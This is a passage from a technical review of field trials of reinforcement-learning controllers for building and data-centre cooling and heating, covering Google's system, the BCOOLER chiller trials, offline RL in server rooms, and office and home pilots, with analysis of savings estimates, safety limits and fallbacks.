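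To test the second version, the developers replayed sixty days of data in two and a half days. Without the anchor and the other additions, the policy drifted until its valve positions were 49 to 90 percentage points from the incumbent's. The revised version starts from the first version's policy, and one of the criteria the developers fixed in advance requires the median distance from that policy to stay within 5 points over four weeks. This guards well against runaway learning. However, the first version's policy learned in the surrogate and has never run a hotel, so staying close to it is weak evidence of quality.

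### The fixed envelope and the shadow run

Every command in either version has to pass a safety envelope that has no learned components. A valve can move by at most 10 percentage points per step from its last executed position, whoever set that position, so a change of controller can't cause a sudden jump. Another check holds the valve for three steps and ignores changes below 2%. The system can write to a unit only if a registry lists that unit as live. A policy can leave shadow mode after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or when an operator decides. It returns to shadow mode automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%.

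Training can't weaken these rules, but they do more to prevent valve wear than to keep guests comfortable. A valve could close completely, a few points at a time, without breaking any of the movement limits. Only the return to shadow mode depends on room comfort, and it allows comfort violations more than half the time. That threshold may reflect how often the existing controls miss the comfort target, but it would be far too loose for a server room.

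The shadow run began on September 19, 2026, with the first version's frozen policy on 104 units. Decisions took less than 0.2 seconds, and the policy generally proposed more cooling in warmer rooms (a correlation of 0.55). On the fan-coil units, which cool individual rooms and which the policy had never trained on, its proposals jumped between fully open and fully closed. The run also showed that the exported log had wrongly treated the fans as always on. They were off in 23% of the fan-coil readings, and a valve provides little cooling when no air moves past the coil.

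These findings are useful, and it was much better to make them before guests depended on the policy. The energy result is still missing because a meter needs repair. Even a working meter would have measured only the old controls, since the policy wrote no commands to the BMS.

### Five levels of evidence and the length of a trial

Ali and colleagues distinguish five levels of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Hotel system in November 2026 |
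|---|---|---|
| Comparison in a simulator | How a policy performs in the surrogate | Done for the first version |
| Scores on held-out days | How a policy relates to the logged data | Sixty-day replay of the second version |
| Shadow run | Whether live proposals are sensible | Under way with the first version |
| Active pilot | What happens to comfort and energy | Not started |
| Certified savings | How much energy the controller saved | Not started |

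This scheme is useful because success at one level doesn't count as success at the next. However many tests the policy passes, none of the first three levels includes results from carrying out its commands in a real room. Ali and colleagues conclude that the replay establishes "fitness to take control", but it would be safer to call the result a reason to start a closely watched pilot.

A building runs one control system at a time, so measuring savings requires an estimate of what the old controls would have used. The hotel system's baseline model makes this estimate mainly from the weather. The relative uncertainty of a measured saving is then

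ΔE/E = t × 1.26 × CV × √((n/n′)(1 + 2/n)/m) / F

where F is the saving as a fraction of energy use, m the number of trial days, CV the baseline's typical daily error (8.6%), and n the 365 days used to fit it. Consecutive days resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.70, so those 365 days are worth only about 64 independent ones, which is n′. The factor t is about 1 for 68% confidence.

By this calculation, it takes 27 days to measure a 10% saving to within 5 percentage points either way. Measuring a 5% saving to the same relative precision, within 2.5 points, takes four times as long, or 107 days. Ali and colleagues round these to about four weeks and four months. These durations assume a lenient standard, under which one result in three would fall outside the range. At 95% confidence, the trials would take about three and a half months and more than a year.

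The formula also accounts only for random error. The 8.6% comes from a different hotel than the shadow run. In a 43-day test there, the baseline was biased by 7.85% because the hotel was using 26% more energy than a year earlier in comparable weather. A shift like that could hide a 5% saving or make one appear where none exists. The planned pilot would alternate days between the two controllers, which should remove most of this bias.

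A four-week trial also provides little evidence about safety in rare conditions. If one dangerously hot day occurred each year and was equally likely to fall on any date, a 28-day trial would have about an 8% chance of including it.

### Google's operators carry out the advice

Advising operators can produce evidence that shadow mode can't, because operators carry out some of the proposals. Google tried this in its data centres in 2016. It trained an ensemble of neural networks on logged sensor data to predict future power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject recommendations likely to break a limit.

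In a live test, the system cut cooling energy by 40%. It also cut the PUE overhead, the energy used for everything except computing, by 15%, which is consistent with the first figure if cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. Google illustrated the result with a typical day on which staff switched the recommendations on and off. Comparing periods so close together at least limits the effect of changing weather.

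Jim Gao, who led the work and now runs a company that sells such systems, gives more detail in *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, an interview on the website of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In the pilot, experts at a couple of data centres reviewed each recommendation and entered it by hand. At a site in Iowa, Gao and the operators thought the recommendations were wrong but tried them anyway, and energy use fell. Gao says the system respected the same limits as the operators.

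The Iowa story shows why advice is hard to interpret as a safety test. Stricter operators would have rejected the recommendations and lost the savings, but operators who carry out advice they believe is wrong provide little protection. Google doesn't report how many recommendations the operators refused, so the software's contribution to the result can't be separated from theirs.

Advice is also slow to take effect. Gao recalls operators tiring of checking their email about every 15 minutes. In the example plant, a setpoint calculated at 14:05 might not take effect until 14:20, after the load has changed. A trial of advice therefore tests a slower controller than the one that would eventually run the plant.

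### Google's move to direct control

The operators told Google that they had learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But according to Gamble and Gao, they said that following its advice took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the software was controlling cooling directly, with the override and automatic safeguards described earlier.

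The reported saving was 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the growth in training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. That is plausible, but the seasons also changed, and one operator described the system learning to use winter conditions to produce colder water. The published account doesn't say whether the comparison adjusts for weather.

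The 30% figure for direct control (2018) and the 40% figure for advice (2016) do not show that direct control saved less. The 2018 figure measures power per ton of cooling against a historical baseline, while the 2016 figure is the reduction in cooling energy in a live test. Google had also deliberately narrowed the range of settings available to the direct controller. A closer comparison is impossible because much of Google's data remained unpublished (Electronics Cooling, 2018).

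A gradual start may also make operators more willing to accept direct control. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) reports on seven years of climate control at more than 30 indoor growing facilities. Operators came to trust the system where it began by only observing and gained autonomy over several weeks. Facilities that tried to go straight to autonomous control had more resistance and more frequent manual overrides. The paper gives no override counts for the two groups, and owners who chose a gradual start may differ from those who didn't in other ways, but the pattern fits Google's experience.

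### Whether Google's system was reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether DeepMind's data-centre cooling system was RL. Irpan (2018), a Google researcher, looked for practical uses of deep RL and found only two, including data-centre cooling. Gao also calls the system RL. Lazic and colleagues, also at Google, describe DeepMind's work as a predictive model of PUE. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) doesn't count the system as RL unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control, but does count the later controller that Luo and colleagues tested.

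The closest thing to such a source is DeepMind's 2022 paper, in which Luo and colleagues write that their "core RL algorithm" is similar to the one that controlled cooling in Google's data centres. They make the comparison briefly and don't fully describe the earlier system, so it doesn't quite settle the matter.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a method counts as prediction or RL. A network trained on the old controller's log to predict future energy use for each possible setpoint estimates that controller's action-value function. Choosing the setpoint with the lowest predicted use improves on the old controller once, if the predictions are right. If the system then runs the plant, retrains on the results and chooses again, it performs policy iteration, a standard form of RL. Luo and colleagues describe their controller this way.

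By this standard, the 2016 system is a borderline case, because it learned from historical data and people carried out its recommendations. The 2018 system fits the standard better, because it ran the plant while its training data grew. The terms "model-predictive control" and "RL" also overlap. Lazic and colleagues use the first in their title and call the same work an application of RL.

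## An alternating-day trial at two commercial chiller plants

Luo and colleagues' version of Google's cooling controller had a harder job than the original. Demand for cooling is fairly steady in a Google data centre, but in a commercial building it changes with the number of people inside. The new controller also ran several chillers at once, which increased the number of possible actions and the limits on them. The researchers named it BCOOLER, for "BVE-based COnstrained Optimization Learner with Ensemble Regularization". BVE stands for behaviour value estimation, which means predicting the results of an action assuming that the controller that produced the data chooses every later action.

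BCOOLER ran the chiller plants at a university campus and a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites, the trial compared BCOOLER with rules written by Trane.

### How BCOOLER chooses an action

BCOOLER is trained to predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. It is also trained to predict the highest value that each of the 24 constrained sensor readings will reach in that time, or the lowest if the limit is a minimum. For example, if the chilled water measures 45.2, 45.6 and 45.4°F in the three readings after 14:05, the training target is 45.6°F, because the plant has met an upper limit only if the highest reading is below it.

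All of these targets are measurements, so BCOOLER doesn't train on guesses about untried setpoints, which the usual target for Q includes. Luo and colleagues also chose measured targets because building managers understand a fixed window more easily than discounting, and because the highest value in a window is hard to learn from step-by-step estimates.

The drawback is that BCOOLER can't account for longer-term effects. If a setpoint saves energy for 15 minutes but increases energy use an hour later, the targets include only the saving. In the slow-warming room from the earlier example, only about 15% of a temperature change appears within the 15-minute window.

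The ten networks that predict the constrained readings also predict power. They have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. As before, μ is the mean of their predictions and σ is the standard deviation.

At each step, the software generates about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy the fixed limits on actions. Most are close to the current settings, for fine adjustment, and a few are further away. The software discards a candidate if μ + σ exceeds the upper limit for any constrained reading. In 95% of decisions, it then picks the remaining candidate with the lowest μ + σ for power, so uncertainty counts against an action. In the other 5%, it explores by choosing at random, with better odds for candidates with a low μ − σ, which favours actions with uncertain outcomes.

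Here is an invented decision at the example plant, where the water in the supply pipe must stay at or below 47.5°F:

| Candidate setpoint | Highest supply temperature (μ + σ) | Predicted power (μ, σ) | Usual score (μ + σ) | Exploration score (μ − σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 45.1 + 0.2 = 45.3°F | 180 kW, 1 kW | 181 | 179 |
| 46°F | 46.1 + 0.4 = 46.5°F | 176 kW, 8 kW | 184 | 168 |
| 47°F | 47.1 + 0.6 = 47.7°F | 170 kW, 3 kW | discarded | discarded |

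The filter removes the 47°F setpoint, which has the lowest predicted power, because 47.7 is over the limit. In a usual decision, BCOOLER then chooses 45°F because the ten networks' predictions for 46°F disagree, even though predicted power is 4 kW lower at 46°F. In an exploratory decision, it favours 46°F.

It favours it only slightly, however. The probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to

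exp(−β(μ − σ))

with β set to 0.01. If the scores are in kilowatts, 46°F has a 53% chance and 45°F has 47%. Luo and colleagues don't give the units, but on this scale an exploratory action is close to a random pick from everything that passed the filter. The safety of exploration then depends almost entirely on the filter.

Daily retraining can resolve the disagreement between the networks' predictions. If a few trials of 46°F confirm that it uses about 176 kW, the predictions should converge. Once σ for power has fallen to 2 kW, the usual score for 46°F is 178, and BCOOLER starts to prefer it.

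This process is slow because 5% of 288 daily decisions is only about 14 exploratory actions, spread over 12 settings. An exploratory setpoint may also last only one five-minute step. If BCOOLER switches to 46°F at 14:05 and returns to 45°F at 14:10, only a third of the 15-minute average reflects 46°F.

Choosing from so many candidates also makes BCOOLER more likely to pick an overestimated one, like the 48°F setpoint in the earlier example. If prediction errors were independent and typically 3 kW, the most overestimated of 100,000 candidates would look about 13 kW better than it was. Similar candidates share most of their error, so the real effect is smaller, and the penalty for disagreement reduces it further.

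### Why the team discarded the rules' data

When the project began, Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data from the existing rules and no accurate simulator. The rules were deterministic, and many settings never changed in the log. Some models made predictions that did not depend on their action inputs. They were useless for control because they predicted the same result for every candidate action.

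The tests of expected sensitivity described earlier revealed the problem. In early versions, some predictions didn't change when a test changed an action.

As a first remedy, the team restricted the networks' inputs. For each group of predictions, they started with the few actions that directly affect the predicted quantities, then added a handful of readings that improved the predictions and were known not to be significant confounders. A prediction of water flow might need only the flow setpoint and some readings near the pump, while a prediction of energy needs almost every action. With fewer readings, the networks had to learn from the actions, and they did much better on the tests.

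They still couldn't learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, even though those pumps consume a lot of power. The likely reason is the confounding described earlier. Suppose the rules always run one pump with one chiller and two pumps with two chillers. The log then shows how much power the second chiller and pump add together, but not how much the pump adds alone.

The team therefore stopped training on the rules' data and used only the data that BCOOLER produced while it ran the plant. This gave them about a tenth as much data, but the actions in it varied much more. The change is good practical support for the argument that more rows from a deterministic rule don't help. Luo and colleagues never ran the two versions side by side, so it isn't a controlled test. The trials were too short to run each version in a range of weather.

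The decision also makes the savings better evidence for learning from live operation than for learning from a rule-based controller's log. BCOOLER's design allows it to start training offline from a log, but the team eventually discarded the rule-based controller's log in favour of data from live operation. Luo and colleagues don't report when they made the change or how well BCOOLER performed before it.

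BCOOLER had very little live data at first. With control alternating daily, four weeks provide 14 days of its decisions, or about 4,000 rows, of which some 200 are exploratory. The facility managers expected it to perform as well as the rules within a few weeks. That would have been unrealistic without the restricted inputs, fixed limits and short prediction window, which all came from people who knew the equipment.

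BCOOLER's own data is also partly confounded, because in 95% of decisions its settings depend on the weather and the load. Daily retraining changes the policy, which adds some variation, but only the exploratory choices contain deliberate randomness.

Much of the remaining work was ordinary data cleaning. The logs had gaps, physically impossible values, sudden jumps and readings from stuck sensors. The team recalculated some values or inferred them from other sensors, and dropped what they couldn't repair. They turned the problems from the first site into a checklist, which made the work at the second site much quicker.

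### Alternating the controllers day by day

Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, point out that comparing two controllers in one building is difficult because the weather and the occupants' behavior never repeat exactly. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by alternating daily between BCOOLER and the rules for three months at each site. Over two weeks, each controller runs once on each day of the week. Gradual changes, such as mineral deposits building up in a chiller, affect both almost equally.

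One day's control can still affect the next day's energy use. If BCOOLER leaves the building slightly warm at midnight, the energy needed to cool it is counted against the rules, and BCOOLER appears to have saved energy when it only postponed using it. Luo and colleagues therefore dropped the two hours of data after each handover. In the room model with a 90-minute response, about a quarter of a temperature difference would remain after two hours, so this removes most of the carryover.

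They then sorted the remaining hours into bins by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the two controllers only within the same bin. If a controller saved energy by delivering less cooling, its hours would fall into bins with a lower load, where the rule-based controller also uses less power. A controller therefore does well in this comparison mostly by producing the same cooling with less energy.

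Economists and technology companies call this kind of design a switchback experiment. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, explain that its results can be hard to analyse because there are often few blocks of time, neighbouring blocks resemble each other, seasons change, and effects persist after a switch. Luo and colleagues had about 45 days for each controller at each site, but they don't report how uncertain their savings estimates are.

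A rough estimate is possible with the earlier hotel figure, where daily energy use typically differed by 8.6% from what the weather predicted. If the two plants varied as much and the days were independent, the standard error of the saving would be

8.6% × √(2/45) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

A saving of 9% would then have a 95% range of about 5% to 13%, and a saving of 13% would have a range of about 9% to 17%. Alternating days may narrow these ranges, because much of what neighbouring days have in common cancels out. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the savings, although the exact figures are less certain.

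With strict alternation, everyone knows which controller will run tomorrow. If staff schedule maintenance or a difficult test for one controller's days, the comparison is no longer fair. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, evaluates choosing the controller at random at a fixed interval, such as every day. The researchers used two years of hourly data from 639 buildings and added the simulated effect of a new rule for chilled-water temperature. Compared with the usual before-and-after method, randomization improved accuracy by a median of 74% and typically shortened the measurement from 104 weeks to 36.

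The Berkeley result supports switching back and forth, but 36 weeks is almost three times as long as each BCOOLER trial. Luo and colleagues ran theirs in the shoulder season, between warmer and cooler weather. They argue that the varied conditions make BCOOLER more likely to work all year. Their argument is reasonable for energy savings in mild weather, but less so for the hottest weeks. At one site the analysis covers July 19 to November 1, 2021, and one of the experiments paused in August for a reason they don't give.

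### Where the savings came from

BCOOLER saved 9% of the chiller plant's energy at the university and 13% at the commercial building. If a plant used a third of a building's electricity, a 9% saving would cut the building's electricity bill by about 3%. The reward leaves out the energy used by the fans inside the building, which may have to run faster if the chilled water is too warm.

BCOOLER saved the most energy when the weather was cool and the load was low. It saved less in hot weather with a high load, though it still beat the rule-based controller. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running near full capacity leaves fewer choices to optimise. For example, a plant that needs all its chillers at full power has little choice in how to divide the load among them.

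This pattern matters for the headline figures because Luo and colleagues weighted each bin by the time spent in it. Suppose the bins were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Conditions | Share of time | Rules | BCOOLER | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, low load | 60% | 200 kW | 176 kW | 12% |
| Hot, high load | 40% | 500 kW | 480 kW | 4% |

The time-weighted average saving is 8.8%, but the plant's average power falls from 320 to 297.6 kW, a saving of only 7%. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts. If they averaged percentages, the plants' energy savings were probably somewhat lower than 9% and 13%.

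Before the trials, however, engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the plants for AI control, so BCOOLER had to beat better rules than many buildings have. It would probably save more in a plant with poorly tuned rules, though tuning those rules alone might achieve some of the gain.

Cumulative savings rose during the trial, as one would expect if BCOOLER was learning. Luo and colleagues offer two other explanations. They fixed software faults along the way, and the autumn weather left more room for improvement. The second explanation fits the finding that BCOOLER did best in cool weather. Comparing early and late savings within the same weather and load bins would help separate learning from weather, but not from the software fixes.

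BCOOLER saved some energy by often setting the condenser water colder than the rules did. The cooling towers used more power as a result, but the chillers saved more than the towers added. In a chart of hours with similar weather and load, the rules' setpoint stayed constant, BCOOLER's was lower on average, and total power was lower at lower setpoints. Engineers could write a rule that lowers the setpoint in some of the same conditions. Simulations by Zhao and colleagues suggest that a plant already using the best condenser-water rule has little more to gain from adjusting that setting.

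Some of the savings may not come from learning. The team also wrote new rules for how many chillers to run, based on their knowledge of the equipment and an analysis of the log, and these rules could save energy by themselves. The team compared the learned controller and new rules together with the old rules, but didn't test the new rules alone, so their share of the 9% and 13% savings is unknown.

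The results are impressive for two complex plants with so little data. Rawat accurately describes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Trane's more recent research takes a different approach. In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a model predictive controller that uses a learned model of a building's temperatures. The company reported savings of up to 19% in early tests, and field trials are still to come.

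### What kept the plants within their limits

The software filter guaranteed the 59 limits on actions regardless of what the neural networks had learned, so compliance with these limits is evidence that the filter worked.

The 24 limits on sensor readings are a better test of the learned part, because meeting them depends on its predictions. For one of the two experiments, Luo and colleagues chart how often each controller met each limit. BCOOLER met them most of the time, about as often as the rules did. This is the best safety evidence in the trials, because the owners had already accepted the rules' performance, and BCOOLER used less energy without clearly breaking the limits more often.

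But some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. If a limit is a degree too low and both controllers exceed it in 30% of hours, the equal rates mostly reflect a badly chosen limit. A limit that neither controller ever approaches is equally uninformative. The useful comparisons are for limits that are hard but possible to meet, especially in the hottest hours, and an average over the whole experiment doesn't separate those cases from the rest.

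An average rate also doesn't show how serious the violations were. Over 45 days, with two hours dropped from each, BCOOLER ran the plant for about 990 hours. A 1% violation rate would be about ten hours, which could be 120 separate five-minute violations that nobody noticed, or all ten hours on a single day.

Luo and colleagues infer from BCOOLER's compliance with the building managers' constraints that occupants stayed as comfortable as before. They report no occupant survey or complaint count. The inference therefore depends on how well the constraints protected comfort, and the team wrote them specially for BCOOLER and revised them along the way.

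### The decision that BCOOLER didn't learn

The hand-written rule for the number of chillers matters even more for safety than for energy. Once the load exceeds the capacity of the running chillers, as in the earlier example of the failed link, no water temperature or pump speed can supply the missing cooling, so the most important safety decision is when to start the second chiller.

Luo and colleagues sensibly left that decision to the rule, and other owners should consider doing the same. But this means the trials don't show whether a learned controller can keep enough cooling capacity in reserve. The rule had already fixed the plant's capacity, and BCOOLER chose among settings whose effects appear quickly.

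BCOOLER also didn't control the order in which the chillers took turns. The plant changed this order only every few weeks, to balance wear between the machines, and a controller that looks 15 minutes ahead can't plan for that.

*Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learner that handles decisions on different time scales. In a simulated chiller plant, it did better than ordinary single-level algorithms when goals conflicted over long periods. Each simulation step takes 20 to 40 seconds, so even simulated training is slow. In a real plant, a learner that can switch chillers at most every two hours would make no more than 12 such decisions a day, and a bad one could leave the building short of cooling for up to two hours.

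People stood by to override BCOOLER during the trials, and engineers also compared its decisions with those of the rule-based controller, traced bad data, relaxed constraints and repaired software. The program that turned BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands also changed several times. The trials therefore tested a learned controller maintained by a team of specialists, and a building without such a team might get worse results.

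### The missing count of exits

Control sometimes returned to the rules automatically during the trials. Luo and colleagues mention finding data faults after noticing that BCOOLER had been "kicked out". But they don't report how often these automatic exits happened, how often someone disabled BCOOLER, or how often the BMS modified its actions.

The violation rates are hard to interpret without these counts. Suppose BCOOLER causes a violation on ten of its 45 days. Each time, the monitor hands control to the rules after 15 minutes, and the reading takes another 45 minutes to return within its limit. BCOOLER has then caused ten hours of violations, but if each hour is attributed to whichever controller was running, only two and a half count against it. The other seven and a half count against the rules, or are excluded if the analysis drops the two hours after every handover. BCOOLER's violation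 rate would appear to be about 0.25%, when it actually caused violations about 1% of the time.

The energy comparison could be biased too. If BCOOLER tends to lose control on difficult afternoons, the rules run the plant for the rest of those days. The bins correct for weather and load, but not for a faulty valve or stuck sensor that makes one hour harder than another in the same bin.

There may have been too few exits for any of this to matter, in which case BCOOLER, the fixed limits and the chiller rule together kept the plants within their limits with little help from the fallback. The reported violation rates are compatible with that, but also with many exits, which would mean the fallback did much to keep the plants within their limits.

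Future trials could settle the question with little extra work by grouping results by the controller scheduled for each day, even if a different one ended up running the plant. They could also include the hours after every unplanned handover. The results would then measure what an owner gets from installing the learned controller together with its safeguards. A separate list of exits, with the time, the cause and the readings over the next two hours, would show how much the plant relied on the safeguards.

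## Other live trials: controllers frozen after training and controllers that kept learning

BCOOLER retrained every day, so its results come from a long series of slightly different controllers. Engineers can instead freeze a policy before it starts controlling the building, so that they know exactly what will run and a month of results comes from a single controller. But a frozen policy repeats its mistakes until someone retrains it.

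### Two server rooms run from a log

The strongest live evidence for training on logged data alone comes from a commercial data centre in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on ordinary operating logs, without a simulator or exploration. During 2024 these policies controlled cooling in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours in total.

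The rooms hold the servers of a large video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units, whose fans blow warm air across chilled-water coils. Every five minutes, the policy sets the fan speed and valve opening of each unit it controls, up to 22 settings at once. Like the hotel controller, it replaces the local loops.

Those loops were PID controllers, which are PI controllers that also respond to how fast the error is changing. They produced 20 months of data in Room A (about 180,000 rows) and 15 months in Room B (about 140,000). A learning controller can probably learn more from such a log than from one produced by a single if-then rule, because the units act separately and each one's output depends on past errors, so similar readings can appear with different fan speeds. The variety is still limited, and during one test period in Room B several fans ran at almost constant speed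 for a long time.

The reward is

r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + e^(T − 25)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + e^(L − ρ))

where f is a unit's fan speed, o its valve opening and L the temperature of the air leaving it, which should stay below ρ. T is a temperature in the cold aisles, the corridors from which the servers draw air, and its limit is 25°C. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the weights β give the four penalties similar sizes.

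The temperature penalty starts to grow before the temperature reaches the 25°C limit. For one sensor, the logarithm is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C, so the penalty favors keeping the temperature somewhat below 25°C.

The reward's energy terms come from the commands instead of a meter. A fan at 60% speed therefore gets the same energy penalty on a busy day as on a quiet one, so the servers' load can't confound that part of the reward. The policy still has to learn from the log how fan speed affects temperature, and confounding remains possible there.

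### Using time reversal to judge untried actions

Zhan and colleagues add physical knowledge in two ways. The first is the structure of their model, a graph neural network that links each temperature sensor to neighbouring sensors and nearby cooling units. This makes the model less likely to attribute a temperature change to a unit at the far end of the room.

The second is time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. The model compresses the state and the action into shorter lists of numbers, z_s and z_a. A network f predicts how z_s will change over the next time step, and a network g starts from the later state and predicts the change in reverse. Call f's prediction d. The two predictions should cancel out, so training penalises

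‖d + g(z_s + d, z_a)‖²

Suppose f predicts that an aisle will warm by 0.3°C between 14:05 and 14:10. Starting from 14:10, g should then predict a fall of 0.3°C on the way back to 14:05. If it predicts a fall of only 0.1°C, the mismatch is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04. (The real model compares the compressed numbers, not degrees.)

The policy maximises the TD3+BC objective minus this penalty. A proposed fan speed therefore scores worse if it is far from the logged one, or if the two networks predict different effects for it. The software can calculate this difference for any action, so the penalty offers some guidance even where the log has no data.

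However, the symmetry is only approximate for a room, because heat doesn't flow back from a cold aisle to a hot server. The mismatch between the networks can also be zero when both are wrong. For example, if fans always sped up when the servers got busy, f could learn that faster fans warm the room and g could learn the exact reverse.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method in their own small server room, which had 22 servers and one cooling unit. In six-hour runs at low and high load, the policy was less efficient without the symmetry term. They also compared several offline methods there under a stricter temperature limit of 22°C. CQL, which did well in the simulated benchmarks, used little energy but performed poorly on the temperature limit, while Zhan and colleagues' policy stayed within it at all three loads tested. Six hours per load is short, but the result suggests that a method's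 ranking in simulation may not hold on real equipment.

### What the savings in the data centre cover

The data centre's operator let the policy control only four units per room at first, then six, and finally all of them. The reported savings were highest once the policy controlled every unit:

| Units under the policy | Dates | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Daytime, May 7 to 9 | 15–18% | 14% |
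| 6 | September 23 to 29 | 16% | 16% |
| All | One day in November (A), just over two days from October 30 (B) | 21% | 20% |

These percentages describe the energy the cooling units used per unit of server energy. The baseline for all of them is two periods of PID control on May 5 and 6, which totaled 14 hours. The highest savings compare a day or two in autumn with those hours in spring. Season matters less in a server room than in an office because most of the heat comes from the servers, but the temperature of the chilled water can still vary.

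Two other tests support the result. When the policy took over all the units in autumn, the energy ratio dropped clearly while the server load and water temperature stayed steady. In Room B, the policy ran four units for two weeks in June and the PID controllers ran them for the next two weeks. The ratio was lower under the policy at every server load. The policy therefore very likely saved energy, though the amount is less certain.

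The savings cover only the cooling units. In Room A, these units drew about 24 kW under PID control, while the servers drew 555 kW. The policy saved about 4.5 kW. Data centres typically use 30% to 40% of their energy for cooling, mostly for chillers, pumps and towers. If this data centre is typical, the policy saved between 1% and 3% of all its cooling energy.

The policy achieved this by running the fans more slowly and opening the water valves slightly wider, which could have made the pumps work harder. Zhan and colleagues saw no significant change in pump speed after the takeover, but a pump that also serves other rooms might barely respond to a change in one room.

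### Two thousand hours without a violation

Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the 25°C limit. The PID controllers also stayed within it during the two-week comparison, so meeting the limit was not especially difficult.

The length of the trial also limits which violation rates it can rule out. A policy that caused violations at random, once every four weeks on average, would still have about a 5% chance of completing 2,000 hours without one. That rate would be unacceptable in most server rooms, and a trial would have to be much longer to rule out a rate of one a year.

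In the early runs, the policy controlled four units while six or seven others stayed under PID control. Those others also served as an unplanned backup, since they would have cooled harder if the policy had let the room warm up. The policy controlled every unit for only about 80 hours of the main comparison.

The policy's software runs on a server inside the data centre and writes commands directly to the units. Each command is the average of the policy's last five outputs, so a sudden change takes full effect only after 20 minutes. Zhan and colleagues describe this software without mentioning an operator override or automatic fallback. The most visible human safeguard was the operator's decision to expand the policy's control gradually.

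### A cooled ceiling in a Swiss office

Engineers can also train a policy on a log indirectly, by using the log to calibrate a model and training the policy in that model before freezing it. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, did this for a 23 m² office in a research building in Dübendorf, Switzerland. Every five minutes, the policy adjusts the valve for the cold-water pipes in the ceiling, aiming to keep the office between 22 and 24°C during working hours.

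The model treats the room like an electrical circuit, in which resistances slow the flow of heat and capacitances store it:

C₁ dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R₁ + (T_next − T)/R₂ + (T_c − T)/R₃ + φ₁S

C₂ dT_c/dt = (T − T_c)/R₃ − P + φ₂S

T is the room temperature, T_c the ceiling temperature, T_out the outdoor air temperature and T_next the temperature of the room next door. P is the cooling power and S the solar radiation. Silvestri and colleagues fitted the seven unknown constants to two weeks of data from the old controller.

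The model needed so little data because its equations already contain most of the physics. In the equations, cooling can only lower the ceiling temperature, whatever the log looks like. This rules out the flaw in the hotel surrogate, where moving the valve often had no effect on the room. The fitted size of the effect could still be wrong. In a week of unseen data, the typical error was 0.59°C, which is large for a comfort range only 2°C wide. The model also missed late-afternoon temperature peaks, probably because it had no information about lights and appliances.

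The policy trained in this model for 30 simulated summers. In June 2023, the best of three rule-based controllers controlled cooling in the real office for six days as a baseline. A learned policy took over on July 1. Later that month, the building's operators lowered the water temperature by 1°C, which raised the available cooling power from about 600 to 750 W. Silvestri and colleagues trained a new policy for the increased cooling power, and it ran until August 21.

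The first policy reduced temperature violations by 69% and cooling by 9%. The second also reduced violations but used more cooling than the rules. Over both periods, violations fell by 68% and average energy use was unchanged.

The first policy's result is the fairer one, because the second had 25% more cooling power than the baseline. Even so, six days is a short baseline, and the weather adjustment is crude. Silvestri and colleagues multiply each day's results by

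(average outdoor temperature / that day's) × (average solar radiation / that day's)

If the averages are 25°C and 250 W/m², the factor on a cloudy day with 20°C and 125 W/m² is 1.25 × 2 = 2.5, so a violation of 0.4°C counts as 1°C. There is no physical reason for violations to grow in this proportion, and one or two cloudy days could change a six-day average considerably.

Some violations were also unavoidable under any controller. On three hot days in August, the office was about 0.5°C too warm by the end of the day, although the valve was almost fully open.

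### A fallback that acted

Unlike Luo and colleagues, Silvestri and colleagues report how long the learned controller was disconnected each day. The building had to receive a watchdog signal that switched between true and false every 30 seconds. If the learned controller failed or lost its connection, the building's default controller took over.

Connections failed repeatedly, especially in the last phase. Silvestri and colleagues excluded days with more than 2.5 hours of lost connection, which seems reasonable because the failures were unrelated to the learned policy and keeping those days would have mixed the two controllers. The fallback kept the cooling running, but it responded to lost connections, so the trial doesn't show whether it would have caught a bad decision by the policy.

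### A heated floor in Madrid

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* describes a 2026 trial in which a frozen policy ran the heating throughout an occupied three-storey home in Madrid from March 24 to April 5. The policy's training covered 200 simulated heating seasons in a digital twin. Every half hour, it chose the temperature of the water from the heat pump and which floor circuits to open.

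Rooms often reached the top of their comfort range, and one bathroom area briefly went over it by less than 1°C. The cause was mostly sunshine, since rooms kept warming while their valves were closed. Because the weather was mild, the trial barely tested whether the policy could keep the house warm in January. No other controller ran the house for comparison, so the trial did not measure a saving.

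The problems are more informative. Two of the readings used in training weren't available in the house, so the engineers had to retrain the policy without them. Humidity also differed from the simulation, because people left bathroom doors open after showering. The engineers added this to the model, along with more realistic weather. A shadow run can reveal such mismatches before a policy takes over.

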